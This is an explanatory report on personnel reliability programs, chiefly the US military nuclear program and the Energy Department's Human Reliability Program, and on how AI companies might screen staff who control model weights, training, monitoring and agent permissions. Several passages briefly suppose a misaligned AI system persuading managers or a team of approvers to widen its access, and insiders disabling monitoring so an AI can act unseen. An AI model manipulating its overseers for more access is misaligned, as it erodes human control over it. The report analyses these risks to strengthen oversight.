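# Personnel reliability programs for staff with authority over powerful AI systems

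## Why screen the people who control powerful AI systems

A personnel reliability program certifies people for especially dangerous duties and keeps checking them for as long as they hold those duties. The best-known example covers American military staff who handle nuclear weapons. Governments run related programs for scientists who work with dangerous pathogens and for officials who read state secrets. Locks and passwords keep strangers out, but some people must have access, and these programs exist because those people can misuse it.

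Reliability programs overlap with security clearances and insider-threat monitoring. A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information. In insider-threat monitoring, an organization watches people who already have access, mostly through its computer systems, for signs of theft, sabotage or leaking. Under a reliability program, a commander or manager decides whether a particular person is fit for a particular duty, and someone with a valid clearance can still fail.

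Companies that build the most capable AI systems now also entrust some staff with access to those systems. A trained AI model consists of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said that someone who steals computer chip secrets still needs the means to build the hardware, but someone who steals AI code can use it quickly.

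The companies concede that they cannot yet stop a capable insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a February 2026 passage in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of the security standard it then applied. Anthropic has been hiring people to counter the threat. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that it hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. In December 2026 the White House announced milestones for the AI accord that six companies have signed with the Trump administration. As reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the milestones cover controls on models, outside auditors and review by company boards,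 but not staff screening.

### Posts that carry unusual authority

Five kinds of authority matter most, and one person may hold several of them.

- Copying model weights. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI companies, list the work that needs direct access to weights: training a model, running it, fine-tuning it (adjusting it with further training) and studying its internal workings. A person who got a copy out would end the company's control over that model. As Delaney and colleagues point out, the new holder could train its safety measures away.
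- Changing training. Engineers choose the data, write the training code and build the automated graders that score a model's answers. Someone who corrupted any of these could shape how later models behave, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage may compound from one generation to the next.
- Switching off monitoring. Somebody maintains the logs of what staff and AI systems do, sets the alarms and reads the alerts. That person can open a gap for a colleague, an outsider or an AI system to act unseen.
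- Granting an AI system permissions. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, need rights to run commands, alter code and reach other systems. An engineer or manager decides how far those rights extend.
- Approving deployment. Before a company puts a model to work, for the public or only for its own researchers, someone has to judge that it is safe enough.

An approver is a member of staff whose consent an AI system or project needs before a consequential step, such as a manager who widens an agent's permissions or an executive who signs off a launch. Unlike an engineer who smuggles out model weights, an approver who consents to a step they should have refused may break no rule, because the company gave them the authority to decide.

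Identifying everyone who controls a powerful AI system is difficult. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on lessons from personnel security for AI, describes "privilege creep", in which employees keep their old access when they change roles and so accumulate rights. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict controls.

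People who aren't employees can also have sensitive access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described arrangements that give outside evaluators source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Within the company, executives are hard to screen because of their rank. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, said of executives in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that "security teams don't have a veto."

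The easiest measure may therefore be to give fewer people access to a model's weights, since those without access don't need to be screened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made reducing access a priority in its 2024 study of how to protect weights.

### Coercion, inducement and gradual persuasion

Martin, a former head of the British government's centre for protective security, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Britain's official definition has covered the whole workforce since 2023, as Martin explains in *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He worries that staff may take the wider definition to mean that no one can be trusted.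 It is still more useful for screening, because a scheme has to cover everyone in a post before anybody knows who will misuse it. In this wider sense, an insider is a person with legitimate access who could use it to cause harm, knowingly or not.

Some insiders act on their own, out of a grievance or for a private cause. Martin and Mercer see the greatest potential for harm when a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs an insider.

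Coercion is pressure through threats, debt, danger to relatives or blackmail over personal secrets. Axios described the risk that authoritarian governments will pressure their citizens abroad into spying. The threat may be against a family member whom no employer's background check covers. A coerced employee usually knows that something is wrong and may want a way out, so Delaney and colleagues want companies to report whether staff have a confidential way to say they think someone is targeting them.

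Inducement works through rewards such as money, a better job, flattery or romance. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that OpenAI has warned staff in training sessions about offers of money and attempts at seduction. The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, fits this pattern. According to an indictment summarized by Axios, Ding began taking AI secrets in 2021, shortly after a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The timing suggests that the offer led to the theft but does not prove it.

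Gradual persuasion is a change in a person's beliefs or loyalties that happens over many contacts, without threat or payment. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a spy keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground with a child, makes small talk with an employee and gradually moves on to questions about the job. The spy is after information, and the employee's opinions never change. But a spy could just as easily use the same patient approach to make arguments, such as that the company is reckless or that a certain AI system deserves more freedom. The employee may eventually put another party's cause above the duties of the post, which is called ideological capture. This may feel to the employee like having learned something, in which case they have no reason to use the confidential channel.

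States are the best-documented persuaders, but not the only possible ones. *AI Security Priorities* describes foreign governments recruiting insiders, and applicants using stolen identities to get remote jobs. OpenAI also named competitors in its training. A political or religious movement could persuade staff too, and Martin and Mercer count terrorist radicalisers among those who exploit ordinary psychological weaknesses.

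The newest possible source of manipulation is the AI system itself. Martin and Mercer imagine one that persuades a manager to expand its access by claiming that it cannot do its assigned tasks otherwise. Such a request would not look unusual. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. An AI system may talk all day with the person who approves its requests as part of the job, whereas a spy has to contrive a meeting. However, a company can log everything its own AI systems write to staff, which it could not do with a spy's conversations. Experiments can test how far AI systems are able to shift people's opinions.

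### The anatomy of screening

A screening scheme starts by assessing the risk of the position. Even an ordinary civilian agency, the U.S. Department of Education (2024), has a personnel security standard that designates a position's risk before covering how to screen the person who will fill it, and then covers termination and transfer. Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into "pre-trust" measures, which come before an organization gives someone access, "in-trust" measures, which apply while the person has it, and "foundations", such as governance and workplace culture, which support both.

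Before trusting an applicant, an employer typically confirms their identity, searches official records for past crimes and verifies their education and work history. Stricter schemes also check for large debts and known associations with hostile parties, and sometimes include a psychological assessment. A clean record shows only that nobody recorded anything bad, and as Martin wrote for RUSI, it is valid only up to the date of the check.

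That date matters because, according to Martin and Mercer, insider risk changes over time, sometimes rapidly, and most known insiders became active only after they had joined. Deliberate infiltration by someone hostile from the outset is less common, although the count of discovered cases may understate it because trained infiltrators have every reason to stay hidden. Even so, if the pattern is roughly right, a scheme that puts most of its effort into hiring will examine people most closely before most of the trouble begins.

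Long intervals between reviews make this worse. Martin reported in 2025 that British policy required a formal review of the standard Security Clearance only after ten years, and of the highest level, Developed Vetting, after seven, and that backlogs often made both intervals longer. He wanted continuous evaluation instead but called it largely aspirational. While a person is in post, organizations do have software that flags unusual behaviour on computer systems or blocks transfers of sensitive files, and channels through which colleagues can raise concerns. Martin judged that colleagues and managers are often the best at detecting problems, and sometimes the only ones who can, since software records little of what people do away from a screen.

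The last step is removal, which can mean suspension from a duty, transfer to a less sensitive post, or dismissal. It works only if somebody also cancels the access that went with the job. Removal has a particular weakness for AI companies, because dismissing an engineer does not recover model weights the engineer has already copied.

### Vulnerability, present state and act

Screeners look for three kinds of sign, and each gives a different amount of warning. A vulnerability is a condition, such as heavy debt, that would make someone easier to turn against their employer. Screeners can find it years before any wrongdoing, but it predicts poorly because most people in debt never betray anyone. Personality predicts no better. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider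 behaviour, but an employer that rejected everyone with such traits would turn away many harmless people.

A present state is a condition that makes someone unfit for duty now, such as intoxication or an illness that impairs judgment. It may be temporary, and a test or medical examination can often detect it. It has little to do with loyalty, since a sober, healthy employee can be secretly working for someone else.

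An act is something the person has done, such as copying files without authorization. Martin judges that automated tools can be quite effective at catching clear breaches of rules. An act is firmer evidence than any trait, but it comes late. If the act is stealing model weights, a single successful theft may do all the harm.

Some firms try to combine the signals. MeriTalk's *'Left of Boom' for Insider Threats* described a product from two American contractors, GDIT and Everfox, that draws on personal factors, outside stresses, worrying behaviour and the employer's own response. It analyses staff emails and chats, and potentially documents on their own machines, for signs that someone is disgruntled. The claims made for the product come from its sellers. Martin complained that some guides to personnel security offer long lists of warning signs that seem to rest on little more than guesswork.

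Screening for signs such as debt, illness or unhappy emails is poorly suited to detecting a change in conviction. A person whose convictions have changed may still write cheerful emails, and investigators have no act to find until that person does something. Even then, an approver's act may look like ordinary work. If a manager comes to believe, after months of conversation, that an AI system deserves wider permissions, and grants them, the log shows an authorized person making an authorized decision. An investigator would have to ask why the manager agreed, because access logs do not record reasons.

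Three questions therefore apply to every screening program, whether it protects warheads, pathogens or secrets. When answering them, it helps to distinguish what the program was designed to detect, what evidence shows it detects, and what its supporters only claim it detects.

Can it detect a person whose views somebody has changed gradually, with no threat, payment or broken rule to give the change away?

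Screening staff with software that reads their private messages clearly intrudes on their privacy. Screening could also make recruitment harder, because AI companies draw much of their talent from abroad and from an academic culture of open discussion. Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* that matching checks to the risk of each case would let American laboratories keep hiring the world's best researchers.

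What could an AI laboratory adopt from personnel reliability programs? As a private employer, it lacks a government's powers to investigate, and its own leaders are among the people it would most need to screen.

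## The US nuclear weapons Personnel Reliability Program

In the United States, military and civilian staff who handle nuclear weapons, or who control the codes and messages that would release them, must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. The Department of Defense sets out the rules in its manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which it amended in May 2022. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) reprints the manual and adds instructions for the Air Force and the Space Force. NATO allies whose personnel have access to American nuclear weapons must run an equivalent program. The Energy Department has a closely related program, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025).

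### How an officer enters the program

Before a newly commissioned lieutenant joins a crew that can launch intercontinental missiles, the Air Force has to classify the post. A post is critical if its holder can cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon, looks after release codes, or has both access to a weapon and technical knowledge of it. Missile crews hold critical posts. A post is controlled if its holder guards the weapons or has access to them without technical knowledge, as a crane operator does. Clerks and cooks in the same unit as the missile crew need no certification.

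The Department of Defense defines access as the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, one of its critical components or command-and-control material. A person doesn't have access if they are being watched by a certified colleague who could spot wrongdoing. Technical knowledge means understanding enough to tamper in a way that normal monitoring could miss, for example to cause an unauthorized launch or disable a weapon. An AI laboratory could choose its covered posts by a similar test, asking who could alter a training run or widen an agent's permissions without anyone noticing. In the nuclear program, commanders must also keep the number of posts to a minimum and review the list every year.

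Screening starts before the lieutenant travels, under a procedure called administrative qualification. A central Department of the Air Force office screens most active-duty staff within 60 days of the assignment notice, while the commander of the academy or training school screens new graduates. The old unit must then keep monitoring the lieutenant until they arrive at the new base, and pass on anything that could affect the assignment.

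At the new base, the certifying official makes the decision. This is normally the lieutenant's commander, who must have enough personal contact with staff to judge them continually. Most certifying officials are themselves certified by a reviewing official at a higher level of command. The Air Force has named its vice chief of staff as the certifying official for the generals who lead its major commands. An AI company that copied this arrangement would have to decide who certifies its chief executive, perhaps a board member.

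The certifying official first confirms that the lieutenant is eligible for access to Top Secret information, which requires a background investigation. The manual requires that investigation to be no more than five years old. The Air Force now also accepts recent enrolment in continuous vetting (automated, repeated checks of records), but still collects a new security questionnaire every five years.

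Medical staff review the lieutenant's health records, including mental health and dental records, and tell the certifying official about anything that bears on suitability. They must evaluate the lieutenant themselves only if the records are inadequate. The certifying official then reads the personnel file and interviews the lieutenant in person, separately from any routine orientation. The lieutenant must also show the potential to master the technical work. The Air Force requires a drug test within 30 duty days before or after a first certification.

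If the Top Secret investigation is still under way, the commander may grant interim certification to someone who already has a lower clearance and meets every other requirement. Guards' entry lists then mark the person as interim, and commanders may not pair two interim people in a two-person team. An AI laboratory could easily adopt this rule, letting new engineers start work while their checks continue, as long as no two of them could approve a sensitive change together.

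### Monitoring and removal

Certification lasts only while the officer performs nuclear duties, and assessment continues throughout. Commanders must observe their staff often enough to notice changes, and the standards also apply off duty. The officer must agree to let the certifying official and medical staff see medical, police, employment and credit records. Colonel Zannis Pappas, who managed the careers of Air Force missile staff, said in Whiteman Air Force Base's *AF improves its Personnel Reliability Program* that "the whole base is tied into PRP monitoring."

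Staff must supply much of the information themselves. The Department of the Air Force requires officers to report anything about themselves that could affect their reliability, including treatment by a civilian doctor or over the internet. They must tell medical staff about their nuclear status before treatment. They must also report colleagues whose behaviour or circumstances raise doubts, and an officer who doesn't may also come under suspicion.

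Certified Air Force military staff take a drug test every calendar year. People in designated command-and-control posts also face random polygraph examinations limited to counterintelligence questions, though scientists dispute how accurate polygraphs are. Missile officers face these examinations only if their post is designated. If an officer is away for more than 60 days in a place where nobody can evaluate them, medical and personnel staff check the records for that period, and the certifying official interviews the officer before they return to duty.

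The mildest form of removal is suspension, which only the certifying official can order. It lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a total of one year. The officer returns to duty if the problem goes away. If it persists, the Air Force requires decertification before the year ends. Suspected suicidal behaviour and alcohol-related incidents both require at least a suspension.

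Decertification requires two officials. The certifying official gives the officer written reasons within 15 working days of the decision, and the reviewing official then has 15 working days to review the case and report the outcome. If the reviewing official agrees, the decision goes on the officer's permanent record; otherwise, Air Force staff destroy the case file.

A decertified officer can ask for reinstatement once the original problem no longer exists. Air Force headquarters decides after hearing from officials at each level below. Someone who lost certification over an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, then obtain a favourable psychological evaluation. A reinstated officer goes through the initial screening again.

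### The weight given to allegiance

The Department of Defense uses general qualifying criteria, nine suitability factors and a short list of grounds for automatic removal. The factors come with examples of worrying conduct and of circumstances that might excuse it. The certifying official weighs them in what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment." The criteria fall roughly into three groups, although a few could belong in more than one.

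| What the criterion concerns | Qualifying criteria | Suitability factors | Grounds for automatic removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment | Mental alertness; emotional stability | Mental and personality disorders; drug misuse; alcohol | Failing alcohol treatment; severe drug disorder; any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks |
| Dependability | Dependability; technical skill; flexibility; social adjustment; integrity; judgment; positive attitude toward nuclear duty | Personal conduct; finances; crime; sexual harassment and assault; security violations; misuse of computers | Drug trafficking; the certifying official's loss of confidence |
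| Allegiance | Allegiance to the United States | None | None of its own, though losing a security clearance leads to removal |

Three of the nine factors concern impairment and six concern dependability. Allegiance appears only among the qualifying criteria, with no examples of what counts for or against it. The program leaves most of that judgment to the clearance investigation. A commander who doubts an officer's allegiance would find little guidance in the manual besides the rule on loss of confidence.

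That rule is broad enough to let a commander remove someone without a diagnosis, a conviction or proof of misconduct, as long as the reviewing official agrees. A commander could use it to remove an officer who has done nothing wrong yet but in whom the commander senses a change. A commander could also use it to remove an officer over a personal dislike or an unpopular opinion. The main safeguard against this is the second official's review. The Department of the Air Force tells commanders that decertification is not a punishment and that they should not use the program merely to avoid risk.

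Several factors concern coercion and inducement. Commanders consider conduct that could expose a person to blackmail, debts that could tempt them into crime, and unexplained wealth. They may also count in a person's favour any steps taken to remove the pressure, which gives someone in trouble a reason to come forward.

An earlier Department of Defense instruction allowed only US citizens and nationals to hold nuclear posts, a cruder test of loyalty. AI companies that adopted such a rule would lose many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

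### How many people lose certification

Herbert Abrams of Stanford University compiled the best historical figures from the military's annual reports (*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, 1991). In 1975, the program covered 119,625 people, and 5,128 of them (4.3 percent) lost their certification. The rate peaked at 5.0 percent in 1978. By 1990, it had fallen to 2.9 percent, or 1,900 of 66,510 people.

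| Cause of decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

The rows add up to 66,133 people, slightly fewer than the total Abrams printed, and the shares here are calculated from the sum of the rows. Drugs and alcohol account for four in ten cases. None of the six categories concerns loyalty, so any disloyal person whom commanders removed is counted under one of those categories.

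Abrams attributed the falling rate mainly to drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Surveys support this explanation. Among service members who responded, the share who reported using drugs in the past 30 days fell from 27 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. The clearest improvement in the record therefore came from a chemical test for drug use, backed by a predictable penalty, and no comparable test exists for a change of loyalty.

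The figures don't support his further conclusion that the nuclear forces contained at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time. They are for people whom commanders removed over a whole year, many of them for negligence or a poor attitude. They also leave out unstable people whom nobody noticed, so the true number could be higher or lower.

An AI laboratory can use these figures to estimate roughly how many staff it would lose to such a program. If it had 200 people in covered posts and removed them at the 1990 rate, it would lose about six a year. The comparison is loose, because the military program covered many young recruits, and drug use was highest among those aged 18 to 25. But a laboratory where only a few people understand a particular system might struggle to replace even one of them.

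The military still collects these statistics. By February 15 each year, every service must report how many people it certified, decertified and reinstated, with a cause for each decertification. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, includes a count of military personnel certified at the end of 2016, but that count doesn't show why people lose certification. Abrams's breakdown by cause describes a larger force under older rules, so current proportions may differ.

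### When colleagues stay silent

Abrams began his study with four cases connected to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 certified people were responsible for about 1,700 nuclear weapons. In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine Michigan, shot two crewmates dead, then killed a pawnshop clerk and himself. The Navy later found that people knew he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

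A year earlier Patrick Jelly, a Marine, had shot himself in a guard tower at the base. In the weeks before his death he had spoken of suicide, stuck a threaded needle into his arms and said he was the reincarnation of a soldier who died in the Vietnam War. Abrams judged that Jelly would have been decertified if someone had reported this behaviour. In both cases there were warning signs, and they were much easier to see than a change of opinion.

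In the other two cases, the killings may have been impossible to predict. Tommy Metcalf, another fire-control technician, murdered an elderly couple in July 1989, and the Navy said its review of his records found no fault with the screening. The following month, police arrested William Pawlyk, who had once commanded a submarine group at Bangor, after he stabbed two people to death. Better reporting by colleagues might have helped with Drizpaul and Jelly, but Abrams does not mention anyone noticing warning signs in Metcalf or Pawlyk.

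Failure to report colleagues was much more widespread at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers there had cheated on a monthly proficiency test. It eventually suspended more than 90 officers, about half of the base's missile crews, some for cheating and others on suspicion of knowing about it and saying nothing. The cheating came to light because investigators looking into illegal drugs found test answers in text messages on officers' phones, not because a colleague reported it.

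The officers had practical reasons to keep quiet. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many believed they needed perfect scores to win promotion, because commanders used the results to rank them. Sharing answers could feel like helping a friend. An officer who reported the cheating would have damaged colleagues' careers and perhaps admitted knowing about it for months. The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base and reduced the incentive to cheat by making the test pass or fail.

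The program's criteria covered the cheating, since they list a pattern of dishonesty or rule-breaking as an example of poor personal conduct. The program failed because it lacked information about the cheating. The case also shows a weakness in having the commander judge reliability, because a commander whose own reputation depends on the unit's scores has a reason not to ask how the crews achieved them. The head of an AI research team might be in a similar position if a deadline depended on an engineer whose behaviour had become worrying.

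In March 2016 the Air Force disclosed that it was investigating 14 airmen at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming over drugs. In 2018 the Associated Press reported, citing records it had obtained, that airmen guarding the base's nuclear missiles had bought, shared and used LSD off duty. Courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing it. Investigators discovered the ring after one airman slipped up on social media.

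Because LSD can cause flashbacks, the program's rules automatically remove anyone who has used it even once. Routine tests were unlikely to detect it, however, because the military had dropped LSD from its standard drug screening in 2006. The remaining safeguard was the duty to report colleagues, but many of those who knew were users themselves and would have risked their own careers by speaking up.

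Air Force security forces now come under a separate scheme, Arming and Use of Force, which the Department of the Air Force describes as functionally the same as the reliability program in its essential elements. The change would not have solved the problem at F.E. Warren, because both rely on drug tests and on people reporting each other.

### Fear of seeking care

Staff also have reasons to hide their own problems. A familiar complaint in the missile force is that people are reluctant to seek treatment because they fear losing certification, and the rules help to explain why. An officer who sees a doctor must first tell them about the nuclear post. If the treatment, a prescription or short-term stress might impair performance, the certifying official is notified and decides whether to remove the officer from duty. In the Air Force, a prescription for a sedative, narcotic or psychoactive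 drug can trigger an immediate notification.

The suspension may last only a few weeks, but the officer can't be sure it will end, and colleagues notice the absence and have to cover the shifts. An officer with mild depression may therefore say nothing. The commander then knows less than if the rule had not existed, and the illness may get worse without treatment.

The Department of Defense has tried to soften these effects. Medical staff judge which facts matter and pass on only those. They may recommend that a commander suspend a victim of sexual assault without revealing the assault. When someone seeks treatment after a personal trauma, the commander learns the diagnosis but not what happened. Evidence that a past disorder is under control, or that instability was a temporary reaction to a death or divorce, can count in the person's favour. The Department of the Air Force also lets medical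 staff describe a condition in general terms, as long as they tell the commander how it could affect the person's work.

Wider reforms followed two reviews that the Secretary of Defense ordered in 2014, after a series of incidents in the nuclear forces. According to GAO's summary, the reviews found that the reliability programs were too complex and that frequent, intrusive inspections left units more concerned with passing inspections than with whether their people were reliable. The military then reorganized its guidance around nine essential elements of reliability. The Air Force moved some of the paperwork to a central office, and the Joint Staff changed how inspectors work.

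Evidence that the reforms succeeded is harder to find than evidence that the military carried them out. GAO wrote that the new inspection procedures may ease the burden on staff. In 2016, Pentagon officials told GAO that measurable improvements in the nuclear forces would take about three years. They expected to need 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and find out whether they had worked.

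The annual statistics can't show whether people have become more willing to seek help. The Department of Defense form for the yearly report covers decertifications and reinstatements but not suspensions, the outcome that someone seeking routine care is most likely to face. Such a form also couldn't count people who avoided the doctor. Anonymous surveys might measure willingness to seek help better, especially if they compared certified staff with similar people outside the program.

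An AI laboratory would face the same problem with fewer powers. Military doctors can disclose relevant health information about service members without their permission, but civilians and contractors in the program must authorize disclosure. A private company would also need consent, and employees might doubt that they could safely refuse. A laboratory could avoid much of the difficulty by leaving medical records alone and letting staff temporarily step back from sensitive duties on full pay, without giving a reason. It would learn less about each person, but employees would have less reason to hide exhaustion or fear.

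### What the program could notice about persuasion

The program requires certified staff to have a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty, so an officer who comes to believe that launching a missile would always be wrong no longer qualifies. If the officer discloses this belief, the commander can act at once, whether it came from a book, a priest or a foreign agent.

Suppose instead that the officer does not report a friend who has spent a year arguing, without threats or money, that the officer's real duty is to disable the missiles. The officer has a clean drug test, small debts and an empty medical file. If the post requires random polygraphs, the officer might truthfully deny any contact with a foreign intelligence service, because the friend never mentioned one. A crewmate might hear the officer repeat some of the friend's arguments, but it is not obvious that opinions should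 be reported, and at Malmstrom dozens of officers failed to report plain cheating.

The manual describes no step for detecting a change of this kind, and its statistics would not show whether commanders had ever caught one. The Department of the Air Force records decertifications under eight cause codes, none of which refers to allegiance or belief, so a commander would have to file such a case under loss of confidence, poor attitude, a revoked clearance or "other." The 10,132 people whom Abrams counted under poor attitude or lack of motivation may therefore include some who had changed their minds about nuclear weapons, as well as many who were just bored. Readers can't use the public totals to tell these groups apart or to learn how many people changed their minds without being detected.

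For such an officer, the two-person rule may be a better defence than screening. It requires two authorized people to be present or to consent before a sensitive act, and it works even if nobody has noticed that one of them has changed, as long as the other holds a different view. A human would have to persuade both crew members separately, but an AI system that talks every day with a whole team of approvers could make the same case to all of them.

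## Reliability reviews and polygraphs at the US nuclear weapons laboratories

The civilian scientists who design and maintain American nuclear warheads work at laboratories and plants that the Energy Department owns but contractors mostly run. They resemble AI researchers more closely than missile officers do, because they have rare skills, can resign, and work for a private employer rather than directly for the state. The department certifies people with the most dangerous duties under its Human Reliability Program, the civilian counterpart of military certification. In 1999 it also began screening laboratory staff with polygraphs, and the resulting dispute led to a detailed public study of what such tests can detect.

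### Which posts need certification

The program's rules form Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Human Reliability Program*, in the government's online edition (eCFR, current to July 2026), requires certification for staff who have access to, guard or transport the most dangerous quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and for those who work with, protect or transport nuclear explosives. Knowledge alone can be enough to require certification, because the program also covers anyone who learns of weaknesses in the protection of weapons and material in transit. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory would cover an engineer who knows the gaps in its monitoring, even if that engineer can't access the model weights.

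A site manager can nominate any other post whose holder could seriously harm national security, but must first analyse the post's risks. If tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, the site must adopt them instead where practical. An AI laboratory could easily copy this step. If an engineer can alter a training run alone, requiring a colleague's approval may do more good than checking the engineer's finances, and it doesn't intrude on anyone's private life.

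### The yearly review

A physicist hired by a contractor to work on nuclear explosives needs a Q clearance, which allows access to Top Secret information about nuclear weapons. The physicist also signs releases that let officials collect and share personal information, and takes a course that explains the reliability program and how to recognize worrying changes in colleagues.

The supervisor then reviews the physicist's suitability from personal knowledge. The department lists 13 kinds of concern for supervisors to report, including deceit, crime, repeated money trouble, drug and alcohol problems, uncontrolled anger, absenteeism, unusual stress and marked changes in behaviour.

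The medical assessment comes next, and the medical staff may not start it until the employer has described what the job demands. A physician examines the physicist and reviews any prescription drugs. A clinical psychologist gives a standard psychological test and conducts an interview, varying the questions according to the answers. The interview takes place every year and the test at least every third year.

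The psychologist may give the results only to the program's physician and the site's medical director, who sends management a recommendation. An AI laboratory that wanted psychological assessments could use the same restriction, so managers would learn whether someone was fit for a duty but not what that person had told the psychologist.

Staff are tested for drugs and alcohol before certification and then at random at least once every 12 months. Anyone who fails to appear within two hours of being notified is treated as having refused the test. Anyone with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02 or more is sent home and kept off certified duties for 24 hours. People who work on nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. The department accepts people who have used no hallucinogens for five years and have had no flashbacks, whereas the military program removes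 people for a single past use.

A management official weighs the supervisor's review, the medical assessment and the test results. According to an older Department of Energy guide for staff, a security specialist reads the physicist's personnel security file, which is updated through a yearly questionnaire. The department can reconsider a concern at this stage even if it resolved that concern in the physicist's favour when deciding on the clearance. The certifying official then makes the decision.

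The whole cycle repeats within 12 months, far sooner than the seven- and ten-year clearance reviews that Martin criticized in Britain. Between reviews, the physicist must report worrying behaviour by certified colleagues and immediately tell the program's medical staff about any condition of their own that needs medication or treatment. They must also see the medical staff in person after five days of sick leave. A scientist with mild depression therefore has much the same reason as a missile officer to avoid seeing a doctor.

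The department defines reliability as a person's ability to follow security and safety rules, and it designed the program mainly to find impairment and misconduct. None of the 13 concerns mentions beliefs or loyalty. The last concern, unusual conduct or circumstances that suggest unreliability, could cover a change in beliefs, but someone would have to notice the change. As with missile officers, reviewers may find nothing to record about someone whose loyalties have shifted but who remains sober, punctual and polite.

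The psychologist's interview offers the best chance of noticing that someone has changed their mind, because the psychologist can follow up an unexpected answer. But the psychologist is looking for disorders and behavioural problems, and a change of mind is neither. An AI laboratory could ask its approvers once a year why they agreed to the most consequential requests they received. Their answers might reveal a shift in reasoning that no medical test would detect, although a person who wanted to hide it could prepare a good answer.

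### Temporary removal and appeal

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must immediately take them off certified duties. The supervisor must also keep them out of areas that hold nuclear material, even with an escort, and tell the management official within 24 hours. The person receives written notice within five business days. The department treats the removal as a precaution that is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits. An AI laboratory that suspended access on the same terms could act on a weak suspicion without ruining the person's career.

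The management official then looks into the concern and either returns the person to duty or writes up the case for the certifying official. The certifying official can reinstate the person, extend the removal while they complete treatment or some other step, or recommend that the site's manager revoke the certification. If the manager revokes it, the person receives written reasons.

The person then has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge in the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals. They can bring a lawyer at their own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine people who spoke against them. Either side can ask an under secretary to review the judge's decision. Military staff get less protection because the official who reviews a decertification belongs to the same chain of command. An AI company could similarly let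 an outside arbitrator hear appeals, which would also reassure employees who suspected that a manager wanted them gone for other reasons.

Still, the rules favour caution over fairness to the individual. The person must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify restoring the certification. The judge may not consider evidence that the person has reformed since the decision, and must resolve any remaining doubt against them. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018), the last major revision of the rules, explains in its preamble that applicants whom the department turns down have no right to a hearing. Neither do people who lose their certification because they have lost their clearance, though they may be able to contest the loss of the clearance.

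During that revision, a contractor, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, complained that the standard for temporary removal was too subjective. The department responded by tying every removal to its list of 13 concerns. Managers kept much of their discretion because the last concern on the list is unusual conduct or circumstances.

The Department of Energy's *zero based regulating* (2026), a rule issued in May 2026, would have ended many of the department's regulations unless officials renewed them. Most would have had one year, but Part 712, which governs the program, would have had five because it helps protect nuclear facilities and information. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after critics objected, but an identical proposal remained pending, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

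### Polygraphs after the Wen Ho Lee affair

In March 1999 the Los Alamos laboratory dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born weapons scientist whom investigators suspected of giving warhead secrets to China. Prosecutors never charged him with doing so, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining defence information. Congress had by then turned its attention to security at the laboratories, and a 1999 law led the Energy Department to require polygraph tests for about 1,300 employees in sensitive posts. A year later Congress extended the program to several thousand more. These figures come from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by a committee of scientists at the government's request.

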